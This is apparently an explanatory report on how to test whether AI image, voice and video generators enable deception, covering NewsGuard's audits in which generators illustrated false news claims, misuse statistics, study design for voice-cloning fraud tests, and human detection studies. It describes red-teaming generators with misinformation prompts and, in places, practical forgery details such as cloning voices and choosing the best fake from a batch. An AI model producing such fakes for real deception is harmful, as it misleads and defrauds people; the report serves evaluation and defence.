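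Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image lists several kinds of safety testing, including red-teaming by specialists and evaluations by staff outside the development team, but gives no results for any of them. The content rules it lists cover child abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, explicit material and bad medical advice. They don't mention impersonation or fabricated news, though Google's general terms of use forbid misleading people.

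Google DeepMind did not separately test the image generator against its thresholds for severe risk, called Critical Capability Levels. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most capable general model at the time, which answers in text. That model stayed below every threshold. Google DeepMind expected the image generator to perform similarly and concluded that it was also unlikely to reach any of them.

This is a reasonable shortcut for knowledge of biology or hacking, because the image generator is built on Gemini 3 Flash and is unlikely to know more about pathogens than the company's best model. But the thresholds also cover harmful manipulation, according to Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. A test of a model's written arguments can't measure how much more persuasive they would be with a photograph of an invented event.

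### What outside auditors counted

Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, tested Google's Nano Banana Pro for NewsGuard. They chose 30 false claims that had spread in October and November 2025, five each on health, American politics, European politics, the Middle East, Russian influence operations and major brands. They gave the generator a short prompt based on the wording of each claim. It made an image for all 30 on the first attempt, including all nine that involved public figures.

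A sample of 30 is small, but the result is so one-sided that, if the claims had been chosen at random, the true rate would very likely be at least 88%. The testers instead selected claims that images could plausibly support, so the result doesn't extend to every falsehood in circulation. It does show that the product would readily illustrate well-known falsehoods of this kind.

Chomnalez and Rubinson also call the images convincing, but that is their own assessment. They didn't show the images to other people or mix them with real ones. The images are also hard to judge by one standard. One showed a Russian passport supposedly belonging to Ukraine's president, another showed Donald Trump on the news announcing a change in tariffs, and another was a graph suggesting that measles protects people from cancer. Anyone could make the graph with a spreadsheet, so it is almost no evidence of what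 the generator adds. The news picture needs a recognisable Trump and a believable broadcast, and the passport might have to look right next to a real one.

In three cases, the generator added credible details that the prompt hadn't mentioned. For a claim about the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, it made a fake screenshot of a social media post from an account with the chief executive's name. Chomnalez and Rubinson think this makes the hoax more convincing, and it probably does for someone scrolling past. But the executive doesn't actually use that account name, so anyone who looked it up could tell the post was fake.

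In October 2026, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* reported that in 80% of cases, OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures advancing false claims about candidates in the American midterm elections. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* reported that ChatGPT's new image generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers, with false stories about European leaders.

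The October result and OpenAI's political violation rates of 0.35% and 0.71% for Images 2.5, the version then in use, can both be correct, although they seem to conflict. OpenAI counted pictures that broke its own policy, while NewsGuard counted pictures that supported a false claim. A picture of a candidate at an event that never happened could support a false claim without breaking OpenAI's policy. The prompts also differed, with OpenAI writing a broad set of hostile requests and NewsGuard concentrating on specific falsehoods about specific people.

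Both organisations have an interest in the results. OpenAI sells the generator, wrote the policy and chose the prompts. NewsGuard sells AI companies safety services and its catalogue of false claims, so alarming results are good for its business. If both published all their prompts and images, anyone could score the same pictures under either rule and see how much of the gap remained.

XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* tested Nano Banana Pro on T2ISafety, a benchmark of risky prompts for image generators, and rated 52% of its results safe, compared with 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Nano Banana Pro failed about half the time on this benchmark but every time in NewsGuard's audit. Both generators did especially badly on violent and disturbing content, which is only loosely related to faking news.

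XSafeAI also reports that Nano Banana Pro often rewrites a risky request into a milder one and draws that, while Seedream tends either to block the request or to let the full content through. Rewriting improves a safety score, which is reasonable for gore because the viewer doesn't see the blood. But it may not help at all when the request is for a fabricated event. A photograph of a bombing that never happened is still fake without the injuries, and the milder version might even look more like something a newspaper would print.

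### From willingness to capability

When an auditor obtains a forbidden picture, the result shows that the safeguards in place that day did not prevent it and that the generator can make a picture at least that convincing. If most viewers would take the picture for a photograph, that minimum is worrying, and the generator may be capable of more. If the picture is obviously fake, it is evidence of very little capability. A refusal does not establish any minimum, because a product can refuse a request whether the resulting forgery would have been perfect or poor.

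The relationship can be written as a simple product. Suppose a generator fulfils a share w of a tester's requests, and a share f of the resulting pictures deceives the intended audience. The share of requests that end in a successful deception is:

successful fakes = w × f

In NewsGuard's audit, Nano Banana Pro fulfilled 100% of requests, but how often its pictures would deceive people is unknown. Suppose one product fulfils 80% of requests and its pictures deceive people 10% of the time, so 8% of requests succeed. A second product fulfils 10% of requests and its pictures deceive people 90% of the time, so 9% succeed. An audit that counted only fulfilled requests would rate the first product eight times worse. If both companies removed their safeguards, and the newly permitted pictures were as deceptive as the others, the success rates would be 10% for the first product and 90% for the second.

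Auditors could measure f using the pictures they already have. NewsGuard could mix its fake broadcasts with screenshots of real ones from the same networks and ask viewers which were authentic. Judging by the cost of Zhou and colleagues' realism test, this would cost little compared with the labour of selecting claims and checking images. The auditors would also learn which of the 30 pictures were dangerous, instead of counting a graph and a forged passport as equal failures.

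Developers can go further because they have access to versions without the safeguards. According to OpenAI, testers had tried a Sora model without the product's protections as early as the beginning of 2024. For the Sora 2 tests, the company used a helpful-only model to make unsafe videos and check whether its filters would stop them. It could also show suitable videos to viewers under controlled conditions to measure how many people they would deceive if the filters failed. Outsiders can't run that test on a closed product. They see only the outputs that get past the safeguards, so the strictest product may give them too few to judge how convincing its forgeries would be.

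## Stating the claim to be tested and preparing the material

A tester needs a definite claim to test, even with full access to the generator. "This model enables voice fraud" is too vague, because it would be true if one expert once fooled one stranger, and no experiment could prove it false. A testable claim specifies six things: the deceiver, their skill and budget, the target, the channel, the decision they are trying to influence, and the existing means of deception to compare the generator with.

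### From a worry to a claim

The table turns the earlier example of a fake executive authorising a transfer into a claim about voice fraud.

| Part | Choice | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Who deceives | A lone criminal outside the company | Operators get only public information and recordings |
| Skill and budget | No audio training, two hours, $50 | Testers recruit novices and stop them at the limit |
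| Whom | Accounts staff who talk to the executive every week | Participants must know the voice |
| Channel | A voicemail | Participants hear telephone-quality sound and can't ask questions |
| Decision | Starting a payment to a new account | Testers count payments started |
| Compared with | An email making the same request | A second group gets the email |

The full claim is that a lone criminal with two hours, $50 and no audio training can use the generator to make a voicemail that leads more accounts staff to start a payment than an email would. The time and budget limits are somewhat arbitrary, but readers who think criminals spend more can see exactly where they disagree, and a tester can repeat the experiment with higher limits.

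Changing one part of the claim can reverse the result. A generator that needs ten seconds to produce each sentence would probably fail on a live call, even if its voicemails are convincing.

The comparison is the easiest part to forget. Suppose 12 of 100 employees start a payment after the voicemail and 11 of 100 do so after the email. The generator has added almost nothing, even though 12% sounds alarming on its own. A third group could hear a stranger read the same message, which would separate the effect of the cloned voice from the effect of getting a voicemail. Measuring such differences, known as uplift, takes a separate behavioural experiment. Testers should also write down in advance how large a difference would support the claim, so that they can't choose the threshold after seeing the result.

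### Choosing which claims to test

Evaluators can't test every combination of the six parts, so they need to know which deceptions people attempt and how much damage these do. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sorted 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people used the AI systems' capabilities rather than attacking the systems. The table gives the four tactics most relevant to deception and how many times the researchers linked each one to a medium or a goal. One case can count several times.

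| Tactic | Image | Text | Audio | Video | Main goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation: acting as a real person | 4 | 3 | 28 | 21 | Fraud (22), swaying opinion (20) |
| Sockpuppeting: acting as an invented person | 17 | 18 | 7 | 6 | Swaying opinion (12), profit (8) |
| Falsification: faking events, objects or documents | 16 | 12 | 4 | 2 | Swaying opinion (14), profit (9) |
| Appropriated likeness: altering or using a real person's image | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Swaying opinion (12), fraud (3) |

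Half of the impersonation entries involve audio, and fraud is the most common goal, so a claim about voice fraud is a sensible one to test first. For fabricated events, the obvious first choice is still images shared to sway opinion. Most of the misuse took little technical skill, which supports using novices as operators unless the claim is about more skilled users.

Falsification has only one entry for fraud, but this is weak evidence that people rarely send insurers fake photographs or employers fake receipts. Marchal and colleagues warn that media reports favour sensational incidents and that companies may keep others private. Small false claims are likely to be missed for both reasons, so an evaluator working for an insurer should use the insurer's own records.

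The frequency of a type of misuse is also a poor guide to its severity. *Mapping the misuse of generative AI* (Marchal and Xu, 2024) describes a company that reportedly lost HK$200 million, about US$26 million, after an employee joined an online meeting in which everyone else was a computer-generated imposter. A single case like this justifies testing faked group video calls, even if they are rare.

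Later figures are harder to use. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost to business email fraud in 2023, and a survey from the same year in which a quarter of American adults said they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. The FBI's total covers all such fraud, with or without AI. The survey relies on people knowing that a voice was artificial, and several respondents could have had the same victim in mind. Both figures suggest that the crimes are common enough to study, but neither shows how much the generators contributed. Marchal and Xu didn't compare AI misuse with older methods such as ordinary image editing, though anecdotal evidence at the time suggested that the older methods were still more common.

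The 2024 data are also partly out of date because most of the cases involved models that took text prompts. Current generators also accept photographs, video and voice samples, so the 2024 counts may understate how often people now attempt close likenesses.

### Which system to test

Testers should use the public product, including its filters, to test a claim about what a criminal can do today. If the claim is about what would happen if the filters failed, they need the model without them, which for a closed product requires an agreement with the developer. The agreement should name the exact version and the safeguards that are switched off, and it should let the testers publish results the developer doesn't like.

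The arrangement is sometimes unnecessary if the person being cloned consents. According to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*, users must record themselves speaking a series of numbers before Gemini Omni creates an avatar of them. A consenting volunteer can complete this step, and the tester can then measure how close the likeness is without bypassing any safeguard. But even with a volunteer, an outsider could not test the editing of speech in existing videos, because Google withheld that feature at launch.

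Testers also have to decide who writes the requests. Fixed prompts take little effort and are easy to repeat, but they favor whichever generator suits their wording. Human operators can revise a request after a poor result, as a real forger would, but the outcome then depends partly on the operator. A good compromise is to have several operators use every generator, in different orders and under the same time limit, and to keep all their attempts. If the results differ more between operators than between generators, a ranking of the generators means little.

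### The effect of choosing the best output

As with pictures, a forger can make many clips and use only the best one. If one clip in ten is convincing, the chance that a batch of 20 contains at least one convincing clip is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A test that shows participants only the first output assumes that a forger won't spend $21 on a batch of 20 clips. Google Cloud listed Gemini Omni Flash at $0.10 per second of video, and the 30% price cut that Nangia announced for version 1.2 lowers this to $0.07. Twenty 15-second clips therefore cost 20 × 15 × $0.07, or $21. Low-resolution drafts may cost less. TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video* gives a price of $0.03 per second for drafts in version 1.1, or $9 for 20 drafts of the same length.

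The 88% also depends on the operator being able to recognise a convincing clip. Suppose the operator approves 80% of the convincing clips but also 20% of the unconvincing ones, then sends one of the approved clips at random. On average, 8% of all clips are convincing and approved, while 18% are unconvincing and approved, so the chance that the chosen clip is convincing is 8/26, about 31%. Making 100 clips instead of 20 would hardly change this, because the approved clips would still contain about the same proportion of unconvincing ones. An operator who chose from all the clips at random would succeed 10% of the time, whatever the size of the batch.

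The formula also treats every attempt as independent. If the generator makes a convincing clip 20% of the time for half of the scripts and never for the other half, perhaps because they need an accent it can't produce, one clip in ten is convincing on average. But 20 attempts at each script would produce a convincing clip for only about 49% of scripts. Testers should therefore make full batches for many different scripts instead of extrapolating from an average.

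The operators have to choose before any participant sees the clips. If testers show all 20 clips to participants and report the most successful one, luck will inflate the score. For example, if every clip fools 30% of people and ten people judge each, there is a 62% chance that at least one clip will fool six or more of its ten judges. That clip would probably fool only about 30% of a fresh group. In the simplest design, operators pick one clip from each batch, and testers add another from the same batch at random and show both to people who don't know which is which. The difference between the two results measures how much selection helps.

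### What participants see and hear

The file a generator produces often differs from the one the target receives. Social media platforms compress videos, and telephone lines remove part of the sound. Compression can hide a generator's small mistakes, but it can also damage lip movements that were barely acceptable. Testers should send the material through the channel named in the claim, using a private account or a closed copy of the system so that the material doesn't spread. If the claim is about an examiner who can ask for the original file, testers should use the original.

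Test files should keep any visible label the product adds, unless the claim involves someone removing it. Some of the TikTok clips of crying soldiers still carried Sora's watermark, so a test using files without the watermark would have been a poor guide to how viewers responded to them.

A participant who calls a fake real may call everything real. To check for this, testers need *matched real items*, which are authentic recordings or pictures with the same subject, length and quality as the generated ones. For a cloned voicemail, the volunteer whose voice was cloned can read the same script into an ordinary phone. The testers then send both recordings through the same voicemail system. If they compressed only the fakes, participants could learn to identify them by the compression.

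Taking real items from the internet causes two problems. Some may have been in the generator's training data, and reproducing a famous photograph isn't evidence that a model can fabricate a new event. Others may be AI-generated themselves. Using an old archive avoids the second problem but worsens the first, because a model is more likely to have trained on pictures that have been online for years. Recordings made after the model's release avoid both. Testers should keep these recordings offline and replace them from time to time, since any that leak could enter the training data of later models.

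The sample used for cloning should also come from a different session than the matched real recording. Otherwise the clone and the real recording may have the same background hum, and participants may find the voices similar because of it.

Testers should also select the real items carefully, by taking a random sample of suitable ones. Real voicemails contain coughs and awkward pauses, and if testers pick only the clearest recordings, the comparison no longer resembles what the staff hear at work.

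### Consent and debriefing

A person whose face or voice testers clone should agree to what the clone will say, who will hear it and how long the testers will keep it, and should know how to withdraw. Marchal and colleagues found audio clips in which cloned voices of voice actors read out the actors' addresses. A clone that leaked from a laboratory could be misused in the same way. Testers should therefore use harmless scripts, store the reference samples as carefully as the finished clips, and delete both the samples and the clips when the study ends.

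Politicians are unlikely to agree to be impersonated, and people who have died can't give consent. A tester can instead use someone well known to a smaller group, such as a lecturer whose students have heard them speak for a year. This works well for testing claims about impersonating colleagues and acquaintances. It is less reliable for claims about impersonating politicians, because most people know them only from broadcasts.

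Participants also need protection. In a test like that of Zhou and colleagues, people know that some of the pictures are fake. The voicemail experiment would fail if the staff knew what to expect, but they could agree some weeks earlier to an unspecified security exercise. The exercise would use a payment system that moves no money. An ethics board should review the plan, and the employer should never learn which individuals started a payment.

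Afterwards, testers should tell participants which messages were fake, explain why the test used deception, and let people withdraw their data. False news needs particular care because people can remember a claim after forgetting the correction, so an invented accident in a fictional town is a safer subject than a false accusation against a real candidate.

### Material that testers may not make

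Some material is illegal to produce even for a safety test. SCL's *This week's Techlaw round-up* (2026) reports that since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence in the UK to create or request a fake intimate image of an adult without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. Because the law covers requests, a tester may have committed an offence even if the product refused.

The rules on child abuse images are older and stricter. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that developers could be criminally liable for making or possessing such images even when testing the safety of their models. Yet the need for testing is serious. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes this material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act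 2026*. Judging by the reported increase, it found only 13 the year before.

Since 29 June 2026, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has allowed the Secretary of State to make regulations creating legal defences for people whom the government authorises to test whether a technology can make prohibited material. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. To be protected, even a well-intentioned tester needs both the regulations and an authorisation, which may come with conditions.

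The defence can cover the offences of creating and requesting intimate images of adults as well as those involving children. But the Act's list for England and Wales leaves out a new offence of making, adapting or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images. Someone who experimentally adapted a model to create such images might therefore need a different defence, even with an authorisation.

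Tests of deception don't require fake intimate images. The harm of such an image often doesn't depend on anyone believing it, and testers can use ordinary portraits of consenting adults to measure how closely a generator copies a person's face. The most sensible course is to leave intimate images out and state that the results don't cover them.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download it and run it on their own equipment. Filters on the developer's website don't apply to those copies, and the developer can't recall them. Puri gives the example of DeepNude, an app that used a lightweight model to make fake nude pictures. Clones of it still exist. A determined user of an open-weight model will therefore have the version without safeguards, and outside testers can study that version without the developer's permission.

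Users can also adapt the model by training it on more pictures or recordings, including those of one person. The government's factsheet describes offenders who train ordinary models on the likeness of a specific child. The Internet Watch Foundation found a web page linking to models adapted to 128 named victims. A test of the original download could miss much of what a model can do after such training.

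Puri, a researcher at RAND, estimated how much computing power this kind of misuse would take. Puri split past cases of disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and other abuses into tasks, such as generating an image or a few seconds of speech, and measured how much computing power small open models needed for them. Consumer hardware could handle nearly all of the campaigns. Ten V100s, an older data-centre chip, would provide more computing power than even the highest estimates, and would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

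These results help with the budget part of a claim, since the price of hardware is unlikely to stop most fraudsters. They don't show whether the fakes would work. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models with under 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry out the campaigns successfully.

Testers can measure how much adapting a model to a specific person improves the likeness by adapting it to a consenting volunteer and comparing the results before and after. They should report how much material they used, how long the training took and on what hardware, and repeat the test at least once with more material or longer training. If the likeness is still improving in the largest test, the result is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Testers should delete the adapted model afterwards, because anyone who obtained a copy could use it to imitate the volunteer's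 face or voice. Ideally, the developer would run the same tests before publishing the model, while it can still decide to keep the parameters private.

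## Testing whether people can tell generated from real

In the basic test, people look at or listen to a mix of generated items and matched real ones, and judge which are real. Most of the difficulty is in turning their answers into a score that describes the generator and doesn't just reflect how suspicious the judges were.

### Sensitivity and bias

In a yes/no test, participants see one item at a time and call it real or fake. This resembles ordinary life, where people see a suspicious photograph without an authentic one to compare it with. But the answers depend both on how well people can tell real from fake and on how readily they say "fake", so someone who calls every item fake will catch all the fakes even if they can't tell the difference.

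Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every item gives the judge some impression of how fake it looks, and that the judge says "fake" when the impression passes a personal threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from fakes and the average impression from real items. The *bias*, c, describes where the threshold lies:

d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of reals called fake)

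c = −½ × [z(share of fakes called fake) + z(share of reals called fake)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. If d′ is zero, people can't tell the items apart. A positive c means they lean towards "real", and a negative c towards "fake".

Two invented panels show why this matters.

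| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes called fake | 62% | 80% |
| Reals called fake | 38% | 62% |
| Fooling rate | 38% | 20% |
| d′ | 0.305 + 0.305 = 0.61 | 0.842 − 0.305 = 0.54 |
| c | 0 | −0.57 |

Panel B catches more fakes but is slightly worse at telling fakes from real items, because it also rejects most of the real ones. If the panels had judged two different generators, panel A's generator would have been slightly easier to tell from real items, but comparing fooling rates alone would have made it look nearly twice as deceptive.

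The formula fails when a participant gets every item of one kind right, because z(100%) is infinite. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, had this problem because each participant judged only nine generated and nine real videos. They used a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. A perfect score then becomes 9.5 out of 10 instead of 9 out of 9, and the highest possible d′ is 3.29.

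A forced-choice test largely avoids the bias problem. Participants get one real and one generated item, side by side or in sequence, and must say which is real, so suspicion of everything doesn't affect the answer. They may still favour the left-hand or first item, so testers should randomise the order. *Real or Synthetic?* (2026) presented clips with sound in sequence, and its 36 observers reliably identified the synthetic ones.

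Forced choice is also easier than a yes/no test. At the same sensitivity (d′), people score higher on pairs because they see two items instead of one. For pairs, d′ = √2 × z(accuracy), and for a yes/no test with no bias, d′ = 2 × z(accuracy). A d′ of 1 therefore gives 76% accuracy on pairs and 69% on the yes/no test, so raw accuracy isn't comparable across the two formats.

### Running the test

The instructions should explain what counts as fake, since some participants will wonder whether filters and ordinary editing do. They shouldn't explain where to look unless the claim is about trained people. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) told participants only that they would see short, silent clips and should give their honest overall impression. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) encouraged participants to rely on cues such as continuity of motion and faults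 along edges, which may have made them better at the task than ordinary viewers.

Most studies make half the items fake, which is an efficient way to estimate d′. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) tested shares of 20% and 80% in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* and found no statistically significant effect on how well people told real speeches from fake ones. People can still guess the share when it is kept secret. Shykula and colleagues didn't tell participants that 15 of the 30 clips were fake, but participants' answers still clustered around an even split. Neither study tested a setting where fakes are as rare as one in a thousand.

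A test's viewing conditions should match the situation its claim is about. A picture editor can study an image for ten minutes, while someone scrolling may look at it for one second. Shykula and colleagues let people replay each five-second clip up to ten times. The median response time was 6.5 seconds for correct answers and 8.7 seconds for wrong ones.

Sound can affect accuracy more than time does. Groh and colleagues' participants judged speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden with 57% accuracy from a transcript, 64% from silent video and 86% from video with sound. Xue and colleagues, Sarfraz and colleagues, and Shykula and colleagues all removed the sound, so their results don't cover the speech that many current video generators produce.

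Participants should earn the same for recognising a real item as for catching a fake. If they are paid only for catching fakes, they can earn the most by calling everything fake. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, paid £5 for taking part, plus £10 to the top-scoring 10% of each group and £5 to the next 20%. Bonuses like these encourage people to try hard, so the results better support claims about attentive people, such as fraud investigators, than about people paying little attention.

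The judges should come from the population the claim is about. Students are easy to recruit, but Guo and colleagues found that people aged 18 to 24 were better than older adults at spotting fake faces. Hearing can matter too. In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested 31 hearing people and 49 who were deaf, hard of hearing or used cochlear implants. The hearing group scored 88.0% and the second group 76.4%, mainly because the second group called 29.7% of authentic clips fake, compared with 11.2% for the hearing group. When only the sound was fake, deaf participants caught 41.2% of the clips and hearing participants caught 90.3%.

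Familiarity with the person shown can also change the result. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), a study with 24 participants, people caught only 23% of high-quality fakes of well-known celebrities. They caught a larger share of the fakes of less famous people, but were better at recognising genuine videos of the well-known ones. Both effects would appear if people were more inclined to say "real" when they saw a familiar face, even if they were no worse at telling real from fake. The paper also suggests that generators may copy celebrities better because they have trained on more footage of them.

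Asking people how well they can tell generated from real is a poor way to select judges. In Xue and colleagues' study, the least accurate quarter of participants expected to score 59% but scored 45%, while the most accurate quarter expected 64% and scored 82%.

### Showing that people cannot tell

Many studies test whether a generator's output is indistinguishable from real media by checking whether people's accuracy differs significantly from 50%. A non-significant result doesn't show that people were guessing, because a small test will often produce one even when people can tell the difference. For example, if participants get 24 of 40 forced choices right, their 60% accuracy doesn't differ significantly from 50%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 45% to 74%, so their true accuracy could be well above chance.

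An equivalence test assumes that people can tell generated items from real ones unless the data show otherwise. The tester decides beforehand how close to 50% accuracy is close enough, then claims equivalence only if the data rule out anything further away. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely between 45% and 55%. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit. The lower limit is necessary because people who mistake the fake for the real item 60% of the time score only 40%, but they can still tell the two apart.

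If true accuracy is exactly 50%, the number of independent judgements needed for an 80% chance of passing is:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 860

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level. The 1.282 comes from allowing a 10% risk of failing at each limit, and 0.25 is the variance of a right-or-wrong answer when people are guessing.

Judgements from the same person aren't independent, because some people are better at spotting fakes than others. If each judge gives 20 answers and the correlation between any two of them is 0.05, the tester needs 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, times as many answers. That makes about 1,670 answers, or 84 judges. A pass would then require the panel's observed accuracy to be between about 47.8% and 52.2%.

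The 5-point margin is arbitrary, and a claim about a million viewers might need a narrower one. Accuracy in a yes/no test is also a poor basis for an equivalence claim, and a forced-choice test is safer. In a yes/no test, a panel that called 97% of fakes and 92% of real items fake would have an accuracy of 52.5%, but its d′ would be 0.48, nearly twice that of an unbiased panel that scored 55%.

The items need to be chosen as carefully as the judges, because they are only a sample of what the generator can make. Suppose accuracy varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 15 points, which could easily happen if some clips contain an obvious fault. With ten pairs, the average has a standard error of 15/√10, or 4.7 points, however many people take part. The 90% interval would extend about 8 points either way, so it could not fit between 45% and 55%. Results from those ten pairs would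 therefore tell us little about how well people can detect the generator's output in general.

With 100 pairs, the 84 judges would have about a 44% chance of passing instead of the planned 80%. With 400 pairs, the chance would be about 73%. It is therefore better to spread the judgements over many items, with only a few judges for each. The analysis should use a mixed-effects model with random effects for judges and items, which allows for differences among judges and among items.

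### Faces from StyleGAN2 to GPT-5

Older studies often suggest that people are close to guessing when they try to tell generated media from real. Diel and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis covered 56 studies of fake images, audio, video and text, and Shykula and colleagues cite it as evidence that people identify AI-generated videos at near-chance rates. The meta-analysis's average is a useful warning against overconfidence, but it combines so many generators and methods that it doesn't show how well people can detect the output of any particular product.

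People's accuracy at spotting fake faces can vary widely between studies, even when the generator is the same. Guo and colleagues tabulate nine earlier studies, five of which used only StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020. In those five, average accuracy before participants had any training ranged from 44.2% to 59.7%. Differences in the pictures, participants and procedures produced that 15-point spread.

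In their own study, from October 2026, Guo and colleagues compared five generators using the same procedure. They randomly assigned 524 people to one generator each. Before any training, each person judged ten single faces and ten pairs. The table combines the training groups and adds the d′ implied by each average, assuming no bias in the single-image test.

| Generator (year) | Single images | Pairs | d′ from single images | d′ from pairs |
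|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 57% | 62% | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65% | 67% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72% | 79% | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 89% | 95% | 2.41 | 2.29 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 78% | 85% | 1.57 | 1.45 |

People scored higher on pairs, but the two estimates of d′ are close for every generator. The improvement is therefore about what the theory predicts from the easier format alone, and seeing a real face alongside the fake probably didn't make participants any better at spotting faults.

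Faces from StyleGAN2, the oldest generator, were the hardest to spot, and those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5, the two newest, were the easiest. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the kind of faults each generator makes. The two newest often produced faces that looked too perfect, which people notice at a glance, whereas StyleGAN2's mistakes tended to be small and local. The polish that wins votes in an arena may have made the newer pictures easier to recognize as generated.

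The choice of real photographs may also explain part of the ranking. They came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, the dataset used to train the StyleGAN models, so those models' fakes resembled the real set in framing and style. Guo and colleagues wrote prompts for the Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 portraits, and participants may have noticed that these differed in style from the real photographs. Each generator's score rests on just 30 fakes. The study is good evidence that a newer generator's fakes aren't necessarily harder to spot, but weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse than StyleGAN2 at deceiving people in general. OpenAI has also replaced that image model several times since.

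After the first test, participants watched a short video on spotting fakes and did some practice questions. Some got general advice and others got advice about the generator whose pictures they were judging. The specific advice raised accuracy on StyleGAN3 pairs from 66.5% to 89.2%, so untrained judges' low scores don't mean the pictures lacked visible evidence.

General advice sometimes made people less accurate. For single images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, accuracy fell by 6.8 points because people became more likely to call real faces fake. An evaluator who counted only the fakes people caught would have missed this drop.

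Five months later, 342 of the participants repeated the test they had taken after training. Guo and colleagues found no significant decline and conclude that the benefits lasted. Across 20 comparisons, the change in average accuracy ranged from −7.3 to +6.4 points, and a typical group had only about 34 people. The largest fall was for StyleGAN2 pairs after general advice. That group had gained 12.1 points from training, so a fall of 7.3 would undo more than half the benefit.

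Guo and colleagues didn't run an equivalence test, so their result doesn't show that the decline was negligible. The repeated images and the loss of a third of the sample add to the doubt. But people did about as well on new images, which suggests that they weren't relying only on memory of the old ones. Much of the benefit probably lasted, but we can't tell from this study how much.

### Current video generators

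Four recent studies tested people on videos from Sora 2, Veo 3 or later models.

In the largest study, Xue and colleagues used Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney to make 21 everyday scenes, such as people cooking, and matched each with real footage of the same topic. They chose the clips after a pilot test, so these aren't a random sample of what the generators make. Sarfraz and colleagues showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 AI clips, six of which Veo 3 made from text. Shykula and colleagues tested seven generators' videos of people speaking to a camera, in 232 sessions with an estimated 118 volunteers. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed 40 people clips of scenes such as bursting balloons, half of them real and half made by Veo 3.1.

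| Study | Fakes | Fakes called fake | Reals called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney | 62% | 37% | 0.66 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3 clips only | 43% | 36% | 0.18 |
| Shykula and colleagues | All seven generators | 53% | 24% | 0.77 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Veo 3.1 clips only | 47% | 24% | 0.64 |
| Shi and colleagues | Veo 3.1 | 64% | 31% | 0.85 |

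The first d′ is an average over participants, and the others are calculated from the overall percentages. In most cases, people can tell the fakes from real footage, but not well. A d′ of 0.7 corresponds to about 64% accuracy for someone with no bias toward answering "real" or "fake".

*DF26* claims in its full title that "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". Its main evidence is that participants caught only 52.6% of the fakes, which Shykula and colleagues describe as barely above chance. The right comparison is 24%, the share of real clips that participants labelled as fake, rather than 50%. If they had been unable to tell the difference, they would have labelled about 24% of the fakes as fake too. The *DF26* participants' d′ of 0.77 is higher than that of Xue and colleagues' participants, who caught more fakes but also labelled more real videos as fake.

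The results for one generator, LTX 2.3, do support the title. It can animate a still picture, and participants caught only 25.2% of the clips it made from the first frame of a real video. Shykula and colleagues rightly compare this with the 24.0% of real clips that participants called fake, and conclude that the two were perceptually indistinguishable. Accuracy on these fakes and accuracy on the real clips average 50.6%. If the answers are treated as independent, the 90% interval is about 47% to 54%, which would narrowly pass an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points either side of 50%. However, this was the lowest result among ten combinations of generator and method, and the lowest of ten is often partly luck. A new test of LTX 2.3 with fresh clips would show whether the result holds.

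Animating a picture isn't always so effective. In a study by Sarfraz and colleagues, participants correctly identified as generated 79% of clips made this way with an earlier LTX model, more than for any other method tested. The study also used different scenes, drawn from films, historical footage and nature.

A clip's subject strongly affected people's judgements of real footage too. Participants called about 52% of the real nature clips AI-generated. Over the whole test, they called about 57% of the fakes and 36% of the real clips AI-generated, or slightly under half of all clips. This is a small lean towards "real", although Sarfraz and colleagues describe a general bias towards assuming that videos were synthetic.

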